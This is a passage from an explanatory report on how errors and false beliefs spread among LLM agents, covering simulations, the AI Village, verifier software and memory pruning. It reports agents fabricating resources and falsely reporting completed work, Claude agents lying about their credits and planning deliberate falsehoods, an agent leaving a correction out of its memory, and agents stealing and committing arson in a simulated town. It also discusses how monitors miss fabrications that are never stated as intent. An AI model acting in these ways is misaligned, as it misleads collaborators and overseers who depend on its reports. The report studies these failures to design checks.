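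Matching choices do more damage when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They set up programs that each requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one in every 20,500. At that rate, one program would take about 22 hours to send that many requests, and 30 programs would take about 45 minutes.

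Each agent's requests made it harder for the others to get through, but an agent didn't have to see another's program to write the same one. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, since they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

### Testing for contagion

Agents built on the same model share its habits and can make the same choices without copying each other, so matching behaviour doesn't prove contagion. Suppose a model working alone picks a particular branch name 60% of the time. Thirty isolated agents would then pick that name 18 times on average, and between about 13 and 23 times in most runs.

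The most direct test for copying is to run the same agents on the same task without communication. If 60% choose the name when isolated and 85% when they can read one another's work, contact has added 25 percentage points. If the rate is 60% either way, there is no sign that copying raised it. Contact can also reduce matching, since an agent that sees a name is taken may pick another. Anthropic does not report a comparison with isolated agents for the branch names, but the agents started simultaneously, so they had little time to copy.

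Researchers have to cut every channel between agents, including indirect ones. In a pricing game, Anthropic removed all direct communication between competing sellers, but the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

Another test is to start the agents at different times. Suppose the six agents on the grant team start an hour apart and all record the same wrong deadline, 14 March. If the funder misprinted the date, each agent will make the mistake when it reads the call for proposals, perhaps ten minutes into its own work. If the date is spreading through the team's folder, later agents may adopt it before they open the call. An agent that has seen both the call and the folder could have got the date from either, so the test works best if the researchers also vary which agents can see the folder.

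A planted error is easier to trace if agents would rarely produce it on their own. In a 500-agent run, *Project Sid* included 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion. It counted other agents as direct converts once they said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as indirect converts if they said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both counts were still rising after two hours. The religious terms are fairly good evidence of contact with the priests or their converts, but an agent might mention spaghetti for other reasons. Even the religious terms show only that agents repeated the words, not that they adopted the religion. The analysis also covers a single run, and no run without priests was included for comparison.

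### Alarm in a line of agents

*How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, July 2026) used timing and blocked communication to trace how alarm spread through a simulated crowd. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and played people with different personalities. About every three seconds, each agent received a description of what it could see and hear nearby. The model then updated the agent's mood and chose its outward behaviour, such as gasping or pointing. The software had no rule that copied a mood from one agent to another.

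In the clearest test, 26 agents stood in an 80-metre lane, and four at one end were panicking from the start. Among the agents that became alarmed, each extra metre from those four delayed their alarm by about one second. Within 12 metres, 97% of agents became alarmed, but only 15% did at 48–60 metres. A cause that reached every agent at once, such as a siren, wouldn't produce that delay.

Durupinar then stopped the agents from perceiving one another's expressions and movements. The share of checks at which the other agents were alarmed fell from 60% to 9%, so most of the alarm depended on these cues. The size of the drop is less certain, because the paper elsewhere gives 23% for what seems to be the same scene with nothing blocked. These figures also describe role-played fear, which may spread differently from a false claim.

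A second scene, in which 24 agents evacuated a building, was much harder to interpret. One agent started in a panic, and alarm rose across the crowd. Agents with alarmed neighbours tended to become more alarmed at their next check, but this link disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between runs and the general rise in alarm over time.

The crowd could also panic without a panicked agent. When Durupinar removed that agent and made the crowd somewhat more anxious than average, its members were alarmed at 83% of checks, compared with 77% for a crowd of average anxiety with one panicked agent. Many agents in the evacuation may therefore have been reacting to the same situation rather than to one another.

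The result in the lane also depended on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the four agents meant to start the panic showed outward signs of it in only 3% of checks, compared with 98% with Gemini. None of the other agents became alarmed in 20 runs, but they had almost nothing to react to, so the runs don't show whether GPT-4o-mini agents would stay calm around visibly alarmed agents.

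## Errors in simulations that run for days or weeks

Most controlled experiments on agents end within a few rounds or hours, while the evidence that could reveal a mistake is often still in the agents' context. In a run that lasts weeks, that evidence may have left their context long before the mistake matters, and other agents may have built on the mistake by then.

A long run also gives errors many more chances to enter memory. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile of one agent in the AI Village, lists 358,414 computer actions over 2,038 hours. If the agent updated its memory after every 40 actions, it made about 9,000 updates. If one update in 1,000 added a false entry, it would have stored about nine, whereas a test with ten updates would almost certainly have shown none.

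Keeping more records helps only if agents consult them. Kozobarich observed that Village agents wrote down lessons and later rediscovered the same ones, and that they wrote guides for newcomers without pointing anyone to them. A confident denial can also make agents doubt an accurate record. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the time-stamped logs, but some agents couldn't find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for amplifying unverified information.

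### Five worlds with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared five copies of a simulated town over 15 days. Each town had ten agents and the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had more than 120 tools, including some for punching, stealing and arson, which the rules prohibited. They needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. A proposal became law if 70% of the agents voted for it.

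| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Stable government, with 98% of votes in favour of proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Rich conversation and constant conflict |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Everyone dead within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Everyone dead within seven days, after neglecting survival |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Heavy participation in government, crime and seven deaths |

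The crime counts come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the developers' own summary. The paper's breakdown for the mixed world adds up to only 237, and neither account explains the difference.

The worlds began to diverge on the first day, when five agents in the Grok world broke the rules and the Claude agents passed twelve measures. Akkil and colleagues conclude that the outcomes were essentially fixed within the first week, so early data might predict how a long run will end. This is trivially true of the two worlds where all the agents had died by then, but the mixed world fits less well. According to Emergence AI, its crime count rose steeply until 8 April, the eleventh day, and levelled off when seven agents died. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but the deaths are a simpler explanation.

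### What changed in the mixed world

The mixed world had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the Grok-only world. The Gemini rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, the GPT-5-mini rate hardly changed, and the Claude rate rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it.

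The rise for Claude comes from three acts by one agent, Kade. Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the town library. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, but Kade's acts look more like retaliation. Nobody burned down a Claude agent's home in the Claude-only world, so that world can't show how Kade would have reacted to arson there.

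The fall for Grok is much larger, but it also has several possible causes. Violence in the Grok-only world often came in chains of retaliation, and the three Grok agents in the ten-agent mixed world had fewer like-minded opponents. They also filled only three of the ten roles, and the "conflict mediator", whose instructions encouraged physical confrontations, ran on Gemini.

### "Shared hallucination" and an agent that never arrived

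Akkil and colleagues labelled the Gemini world a "shared hallucination", meaning that its agents communicated a lot and kept up elaborate shared stories with no basis in the verifiable state of the world, while violations kept accumulating. They chose the label themselves from a short list of descriptions and didn't count the false claims or the agents that believed each one, so the label doesn't establish false consensus. They also applied the list loosely. They labelled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance", which by definition requires an intact population, although all its agents had died.

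A false belief in the mixed world is better documented. The agents proposed creating a new resident called Lux, and the Town Hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival. They passed a welcome protocol, and the two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, published an open letter to Lux headed "Your Arrival Changes Everything".

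The first mistake was probably made by the Town Hall administrator, a separate language model that the platform runs to carry out approved proposals and update their status. Every resident's instructions included a list of the town's residents, and Lux was never on it, but an agent that expected a newcomer any day could easily explain the absence. Akkil and colleagues count a claim about Lux as misinformation, although an agent that trusted the official status would not have intended to mislead.

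The Claude world had no crime, but its agents still made false statements. Akkil and colleagues checked statements against the credit ledger and confirmed 18 cases in which Claude agents pleaded that they had no credits left when they still had some. That was the most in any world, though one plea sent to five agents counted as five cases. Claude agents also planned to spread claims they knew to be false, in what they declared to be experiments on how the population would react.

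The ledger mattered because the automatic judge made many mistakes. The judge flagged 28 statements in the mixed world as deceptive, but the check confirmed only 12. Some of the other 16 were true reports of theft or arson.

### How much one run can show

The developers ran each of the five worlds several times but don't say how many, and they report only one representative run of each. They state that the numbers varied between runs while the broad outcome stayed the same. Even if "several" meant three, a different outcome could still have a probability of 63% in each run, since three runs without it would then occur about 5% of the time.

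The study shows that the same rules can lead to very different societies, and the developers' assurance makes the largest contrasts more credible. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that it can't establish how often each outcome occurs or support a ranking of the models. The ten agents in a town influenced one another, so they don't count as ten independent tests. The study also used cheaper models rather than the companies' strongest.

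### The mailing list that never existed

Readers can trace a single false belief from beginning to end in the AI Village's records. In May 2025, four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, by the Village's organisers, describes what happened after the agents chose a park for the event.

OpenAI's o3 told the other agents about a mailing list of 93 people, which it had invented. It asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the missing contacts.

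AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), an AI-written timeline with quotations from the chat, adds that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist. The agents kept searching even after several people told them that there had never been a list. On day 73, the Village's director also told them that some sign-up responses they believed lost had never existed. The director thought that one agent had hallucinated the responses and that all the agents had then recorded them in memory.

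Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, but the result contained the agents and the Village's help desk. Sonnet's version also had three venues, and o3 later added some media outlets. The agents finally accepted that the list had never existed. Two days before the event, Opus opened the real sign-up form and found eight genuine responses that nobody had noticed. The event drew 23 people.

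The two accounts differ on when this began. The timeline dates the list to day 63, a week before the agents chose the park, while the organisers say it came afterwards. In both accounts, o3's false claim led to a long search that human corrections didn't immediately stop.

Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the error took up more than eight hours of every agent's time, about a sixth of the 48 hours spent on the goal. Tekofsky attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement. The empty file that Sonnet created probably helped too. Until then, the agents' only evidence for the list was o3's claim. The file had the right name and number, and the agents could mistake its emptiness for lost data.

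### Which failures stay local

Sonnet could have stopped the cascade by asking o3 where the list was. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies failing to ask for clarification as one of 14 types of failure. Its dataset has more than 1,600 records of agent teams running on models that are now old.

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
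| Coordination | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

These types classify errors by what went wrong, not by how far they spread, but some give other agents more false information to build on. Repeating a step mostly wastes the agent's own time. Gemini 2.5 Pro once sent more than 40 near-identical messages announcing that it would stop using its computer, which were a nuisance but gave the other agents no false facts to work from. An agent that stops too early or checks work incorrectly may wrongly report that a task is complete, and other agents may then start the next task based on that report.

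Where an agent puts its output also affects how far an error spreads. Sonnet's misunderstanding became a problem for everyone because Sonnet turned it into a shared file. If Sonnet had noted privately that it couldn't find the list, the misunderstanding might have gone no further.

### Reports of work that nobody did

False reports of progress are especially likely to cascade because they give other agents no reason to check the work. On its first day in the Village, o4-mini told the others that the story was about 4,500 words long without having opened it. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests after doing only a fraction of them. Tekofsky also describes Claude Sonnet 3.7 reporting a working controller for wheeled robots that it had never tested, and Claude Opus 4.1 claiming to be winning at mahjong without having matched a single pair.

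These agents seldom stated an intention to deceive. The Village team searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. A monitor that looks only for stated intent would therefore miss many false reports. The number of false reports that were deliberate is uncertain, since a summary can leave out part of the reasoning.

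Newer models seem to do better, but the problem still exists. Tekofsky reports that agents in late 2025 tended to be more truthful than those from earlier that year, and that GPT-5.2 had not invented resources the way o3 had. The organisers eventually removed o3 because it kept spreading hallucinated information. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, an AI-written profile of an agent that joined in March 2026, describes that agent as the one most likely to report a victory a little early. The Village has only one copy of each model, so a habit may come from that copy's accumulated memory rather than the model itself.

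### Misclicks remembered as bugs

An agent's memory can shape its habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, often clicked the wrong button and recorded the result as a software bug. The next time something went wrong, that record gave it a reason to suspect another bug. Its reports also led other agents to doubt their own computers.

Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, describe a week in which a Gemini agent led the others in documenting 26 supposed bugs. They write that the Claude agents, usually the most stable, sometimes stopped attempting tasks they could have done because they believed the system was broken. At one point, the agents convinced themselves that the staff hadn't spoken to them for two months. These are informal observations by two enthusiasts, who did not measure how often such beliefs spread.

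In December 2025, the Village's director told the agents that most of the problems were their own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded that its whole account of the bugs had been wrong. Gemini 3 Pro requested a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs as proof. When they couldn't be reproduced, it wrote in its memory that it had disproved them itself, and left out the director's correction. Its memory then held the right conclusion but not the evidence that the director had been a reliable source.

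Gemini 2.5 Pro's recovery didn't last, and by June 2026 it was claiming that an adversary was blocking its network connection. On 22 June, the organisers asked the other agents to help. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), another AI-written timeline, the agents persuaded it to download a web page and simulate installing a program before changing its firewall. Both tests worked, and Gemini withdrew its claim.

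AI Village's *Saving Gemini* puts the recovery at nine minutes, although the timestamps in the timeline suggest about an hour. Gemini said it changed its mind because of the two tests, but about 15 agents had joined the effort, so social pressure may have contributed. The belief was also unusually easy to test, because a single successful download is strong evidence against a network blockade. By comparison, another failed search for a mailing list can't prove that the list never existed.

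A week later, Gemini still had the correction in its memory and was again working on the goals the organisers set. It was no better at achieving them than before, and it had gone back to blaming its misclicks on bugs.

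## Checking claims before they spread

People in the AI Village usually corrected a false belief after agents had spent hours or days acting on it. A verifier, an agent or program that checks claims before others may rely on them, can catch the error earlier. On the grant team, it could compare the date in the reader's message with the funder's call, find that the call gives 4 March and the message 14 March, and return the message before the planner builds a schedule on it.

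### What each kind of check changes

In the spread equation, an agent's chance of adopting a false claim depends on the transmission probability β and how many teammates expose it to the claim. The recovery rate δ is the agent's chance of later dropping the claim.

A reviewing agent lowers the transmission rate, β, if it reads every message before delivery and stops the false ones. If it reads messages at the same time as everyone else, it can only persuade agents to drop false claims they have already accepted, which raises the recovery rate, δ. By then the error may have spread through the team.

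A reviewer with no outside documents has to judge claims by whether they are plausible. Singh and Pawar asked five models to find planted errors in figures from company filings without showing them the filings. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, flagged 87.0% of the errors, and the weakest, Llama 3 70B, flagged 51.4%. A cost that is 13% too high still looks reasonable for a large company, and the models caught only 49–86% of the wrong dollar amounts, depending on the model, compared with 71–98% of the wrong percentages.

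Retrieving outside evidence gives the reviewer something to compare the claim with. It lowers β if it happens before the claim is delivered, and raises δ if an agent that already holds the claim looks it up again.

A provenance record lists where each claim came from, what it is based on and whether anyone has confirmed it. When two teammates repeat a claim that they took from the same agent, the record shows a single source, so a recipient can count one exposure instead of two. This removes a factor from the product in the spread equation, even if β stays the same. The record can also keep unconfirmed claims out of the stores that agents search for evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that agents need such records because stored errors can look like corroboration when agents retrieve them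 later. It is a position paper and does not measure the benefit of provenance.

### How good a verifier has to be

Suppose a verifier misses a share m of the messages that contain a false claim, and each miss is a matter of chance. A message then convinces its recipient with probability mβ instead of β, and the reproduction number falls from R to mR. This is below 1 when

m < 1/R

so the verifier has to catch more than 1 − 1/R of the false messages. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out what share of a population to vaccinate. The table applies it to reproduction numbers from the epidemic models.

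| Team without checks | Reproduction number R | Share of false messages to catch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jamshidi's six agents under attack, five rounds | 1.08 | 7% |
| The same agents, ten rounds | 1.32 | 24% |
| AutoGen, fit with δ = 0.10 | 7.8 | 87% |
| Six fully connected agents, codeword values | 74 | 98.6% |
| AutoGen, fit with δ = 0.002 | 545 | 99.8% |

The two AutoGen rows describe the same framework, so uncertainty about the recovery rate δ makes a large difference to how many false messages the verifier must catch. If agents almost never drop a false claim, the verifier has to be nearly perfect. Even a moderate recovery rate makes this requirement much lower. If δ rose from 0.025 to 0.5 in the fully connected group of six, the verifier would need to catch only 73% of the false messages.

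### Checking one claim at a time

Xie and colleagues designed software that intercepts messages between agents without changing who can contact whom. They meant it to lower β by keeping unverified claims out of the shared context, and to raise δ by prompting corrections before agents settle on a belief. Suppose the reader sends "The deadline is 14 March, and applicants must include a budget." The software handles this message in five steps.

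1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into single claims, here one about the deadline and one about the budget.
2. A small model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another compares each claim with the record of confirmed claims.
3. The software marks a claim as supported if it follows from the record, contradicted if it conflicts with the record, and unknown otherwise.
4. For an unknown claim, the software can retrieve evidence from a knowledge base and have GPT-4o-mini judge it. A claim judged true enters the confirmed record, and a claim judged false becomes contradicted. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the claim stays unknown.
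5. If any claim is contradicted, the software blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it deletes the contradicted claims and sends the rest, with a warning on those still unknown.

The fourth step uses the most resources, so the software has three modes. Speed mode skips it and forwards unknown claims with an uncertainty tag. Balanced mode verifies unknown claims only from agents that summarise, combine or decide, because their errors reach more of the team. Strict mode verifies every unknown claim.

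Xie and colleagues tested these modes on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph by planting one false claim in each run. They compared the modes with self-review, in which each agent rereads and revises its message before sending it, and with two existing safeguards. AGrail checks whole messages, and a control-flow guard checks which agent may act next. They counted a result as safe if the final product was usable and didn't contain the planted error.

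| Check | Uninfected share | Safe results | Tokens per safe result | Seconds per safe result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-review | 0.32 | 0.32 | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 0.89 | 0.88 | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 0.93 | 0.91 | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 0.94 | 0.93 | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 0.79 | 0.11 | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 0.76 | 0.16 | 13,323 | 65 |

The mode that used the fewest tokens provided most of the benefit. Strict used almost twice as many tokens as Balanced, and with about 1,080 runs per mode, its lead of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. These results are averages, and the software did less well in some settings. On LangGraph, each of the three modes left only 76.7% of runs uninfected for one type of planted claim.

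The token figures also make self-review look more efficient than it was, because they average only the runs that ended safely. If failed runs used about as many tokens as successful ones, self-review would have used roughly 40,000 tokens per safe result, compared with about 24,000 for Speed.

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept most final products free of the error, but the products were seldom usable. When AGrail finds a problem, it replaces the whole message with a placeholder, so the next agent also loses the true parts of the message. Splitting messages into claims avoids much of this loss.

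### Detection without blocking

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the software one at a time. When it still detected false claims but no longer blocked or returned them, only 3.1% of runs stayed uninfected, about the same as the 2.2% with no defence. These runs used 34,991 tokens on average, nearly five times as many as undefended ones. Without detection, 14.4% stayed uninfected, and without splitting messages into claims, 40.0% did.

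Singh and Pawar found something similar in their chain of four agents. When a checking program ran only after the last agent, 58.4% of planted figures remained in the final report, compared with 60.7% with no checks. When the same program ran after every agent, 16.2% remained. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to timing, but the check at the end could only flag errors, since no later agent could correct them. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of checking early from the benefit of being able to act on the result.

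The program stopped a correct figure only once in 266 interventions. However, the reports averaged 3.93 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.44 when the check came only at the end. In 87 of the 266 cases, the program removed the wrong figure but the next agent didn't use the correct one, which left a gap in the report. The program had reference values to compare against, so its accuracy is close to the best a team could hope for.

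### Slower spread, but not a lower threshold

The fitted values suggest that the software designed by Xie and colleagues did only part of what they intended. In Strict mode, β fell from 0.42 to 0.04 in LangGraph and from 0.26 to 0.05 in AutoGen. But the recovery rate, which was meant to rise, fell from 0.08 to zero in LangGraph and from 0.10 to zero in AutoGen.

If agents never recover from the error, the growth condition still holds, so the model predicts that the error would keep spreading, but more slowly. In AutoGen, the number of agents in error would at first double about every 5 rounds with the software, compared with every 1.3 rounds without it. The runs ended before this slower spread mattered, with error coverage at 8%, compared with 76% without the software. In a project lasting hundreds of rounds, the same check might only delay the error.

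The zero recovery rates could be an artefact of the fit, since few agents adopted the error and there were few recoveries to observe. But even if δ had stayed at 0.10 in AutoGen, the fall in β of about 81% would have reduced the reproduction number only from 7.8 to 1.5. Reducing it to 1 would have required a fall of 87%.

### Trust scores and switched-off agents

Jamshidi tested a defence that judges whole agents by the claims they make. A verifier compares the claims in each agent's answer with outside evidence and calculates H, the share that are hallucinated. The agent's trust weight is then

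w = 1/(1 + λH)

where λ sets how sharply trust falls. With λ at 5, an agent whose claims are 20% hallucinated has a weight of 0.5. If H rises above a threshold, the system also switches the agent off. This removes the agent's links, which can lower the spectral radius ρ. Jamshidi intends the trust weights to reduce an unreliable agent's influence on others, which would lower β for that sender, but in the published algorithm they count only in the final vote.

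In the main test, the full defence reduced the hallucination rate from 0.118 to 0.072 and the reproduction number from 1.08 to 0.81. Verification contributed most, reducing the hallucination rate to 0.089 on its own, compared with 0.097 for trust weighting and 0.104 for switching agents off.

The defended team used only about 10% more tokens than the undefended team. Verification without switching agents off used more tokens than the full defence, presumably because every agent kept writing. A stricter threshold lowered the hallucination rate further, to 0.061, but switched off an average of 1.9 of the six agents. Accuracy fell to 0.841, from 0.867 at the main threshold, probably because the team had lost some useful contributors.

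Jamshidi also tested what happens when the verifier is unreliable, by randomly changing some of its decisions.

| Decisions changed | Hallucination rate | Reproduction number |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.072 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.086 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.101 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 1.07 |
| 40% | 0.142 | 1.18 |

At 30%, the defence was no better than having none, and at 40% it was worse. The actual verifier seems to be well within the safe range, since it agreed with human annotators on 92.7% of 1,000 claims.

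Of the three attacks Jamshidi tried, biasing the verifier towards accepting unsupported claims led to the highest hallucination rate without the defence, 0.164, although this attack also involved the most false claims. The defence reduced the rate to 0.092. It's unclear how, because the trust weights and the decision to switch an agent off both depend on the biased verifier's judgements.

### Verifiers that share the author's blind spots

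Random mistakes by the verifier are a mild test, because a verifier that misses a false claim once will probably catch it when another agent repeats it. A real verifier may accept the same false claim every time.

Suppose R is 5 and a verifier catches 90% of false messages. If its misses are random, R falls to 0.5 and every error tends to die out. If the verifier instead always misses the same one in ten false claims, R stays at 5 for those claims, and they spread as if there were no check. The average catch rate is 90% in both cases, so a high average doesn't guarantee that the catch rate for each claim exceeds 1 − 1/R, which is what stops that claim from spreading.

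A cheap verifier can miss many of a capable model's errors. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check answers to school maths problems without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a version with 14 billion, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were subtler. A verifier that passes 55% of false messages can keep the reproduction number below 1 only if that number would be below about 1.8 without the verifier.

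The people running the system can also miss the failure. When Rajput and colleagues used the verifier's own judgements to estimate how many delivered answers were wrong, the estimate stayed near 3% while the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. A team that uses the same verifier to block errors and to measure error coverage would undercount errors in the same way.

Using a verifier from another model family helps. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared how models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. They measured the gain from verification as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the answering model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers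 are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 6 points.

Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when models checked themselves. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Self-checking may help least partly because some reasoning models already check their work while answering, which leaves fewer errors for the same model to find in a second check. Lu and colleagues found signs of such checking in 96% of Qwen3 outputs.

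### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after controlling for whether they shared a developer. When one model judged another, it tended to mark wrong answers as correct if it would have given them itself.

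The overlap in wrong answers can be higher in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1–0.3 as typical for people. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research and because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

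Correlation limits what a panel of verifiers can add. If n verifiers have an average error correlation of c, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. The correct answer here was the majority view of 100 people on sentences chosen to include many that people disagree about, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

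Stronger judges make fewer errors, but their errors are no less correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If the errors were independent, two such judges would both be wrong on about 0.6% of items. Hossain and colleagues found shared errors at 7.7 times that rate, or about 5%. Adding a second judge therefore cuts uncaught errors from 8% of items to about 5%, rather than to 0.6%.

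A weaker model may sometimes be the better second verifier. The errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. The small models were wrong about 34% of the time, but at that correlation a frontier judge and a small one would both be wrong on only about 3.6% of items. But the small model would raise many false objections, so the team would need a way to settle disagreements. A simple majority vote doesn't settle them well. The majority of six frontier judges and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

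A team could also look for verifiers that write differently from the model they check. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked 38 models the same open-ended questions and compressed pairs of their answers together, because texts that share patterns compress into a smaller file than texts that don't. On ten separate benchmarks, the pairs of models with the least similar patterns shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Similarity in the answers' meaning made almost no difference. The link between shared patterns and shared errors was modest, and the study did not test one model checking another's work.

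### Evidence from a contaminated store

Retrieval helps only if the source is independent of the claim. If a verifier on the grant team searched the team's folder for the deadline, it would find the planner's schedule and might confirm 14 March. The fabricator's articles misled agents on the simulated web in much the same way. Searching a store that already contains the error can raise β.

Xie and colleagues reduce this risk by trusting only confirmed claims and evidence from designated tools. But they built the knowledge base for their tests themselves, and a team working on a new question may have no reliable source to consult.

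Errors can also enter the confirmed record. The software passes a claim that follows from the record without another check, and returns a claim that conflicts with it to the sender. If the verifier once confirmed 14 March by mistake, the software would pass every later repetition and reject any report of 4 March. A provenance record would make the mistake easier to trace, but only if something prompted an agent or a person to look.

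### True claims that get blocked

A verifier can catch more false claims by rejecting more claims overall, including true ones. On harder maths problems, Rajput and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 passed only about 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers. However, it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, and so rejected roughly one correct answer in seven. If messages had to pass three such checks in a row, and the checks made their mistakes independently, about 62% of correct messages would get through at the first attempt.

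In Xie and colleagues' software, the small model that compares claims with the record makes a similar trade-off. On a small test set of human-labelled claims, probably only about 50, it marked 2.3% of the unsupported claims as supported, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini. But judging by the reported percentages, it recognised only about half of the supported claims, while GPT-4o-mini recognised nearly all of them. The software treats many of the supported claims it misses as unknown, so they go through extra verification in Strict mode and carry an uncertainty tag in Speed mode.

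A verifier that requires a second source would hold back facts that only one agent has, like those in the hidden-profile experiments. A group that relied on it could look more careful while making worse decisions.

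## Pruning memory and correcting beliefs already held

A false claim that gets past a verifier can stay in an agent's memory for weeks, so teams also need ways to remove beliefs that agents already hold. In the epidemic models, this means raising the recovery rate δ. Teams can prune the memory, mark doubtful entries without deleting them, or restore the memory to an earlier state.

| Method | What it removes | What it may lose |
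|---|---|---|
| Strict rules for storage | Results that fail a check, before they enter memory | Correct results that the check wrongly rejects |
| Expiry by age | Everything older than a set limit | Old facts that are still true |
| Deletion after bad outcomes | Entries that agents used in tasks that went badly | Good entries that agents happened to use on hard tasks |
| Marking as unconfirmed | Nothing, but agents can't act on doubtful entries | The use of true facts that nobody has confirmed yet |
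| Rollback to an earlier state | Everything written since a chosen time | Correct work done since then |

Deleting entries by age is a weak defence against an error that agents keep repeating. On the grant team, it would not delete the wrong deadline of 14 March any sooner than the right one of 4 March. Each time an agent copied the wrong date into a new note, the age of that note would start at zero.

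### Storage and deletion rules compared

Xiong and colleagues compared several of these rules on their hospital, driving and network agents. Saving only the runs that matched a known correct answer worked well, but most agents don't have known answers to check against, so the team also tried having a language model judge which runs to save.

With this judge, the hospital agent answered 31.4% of questions correctly, compared with 16.9% using only its original examples. The driving agent did worse with the judge (37.0%) than with its original examples (40.5%).

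The judge added 1,781 runs to the hospital agent's memory, but the agent answered only about 750 of its 2,392 questions correctly, so more than half of the saved runs must have been wrong. The agent still did almost twice as well as with its original examples, which suggests that a memory with many errors can be better than a very small one.

Xiong and colleagues then added two deletion rules. One removed examples that the agent had rarely retrieved over a recent period. The other removed examples that the agent had retrieved more than a set number of times, if the tasks that used them had gone badly on average. The table gives each agent's success rate.

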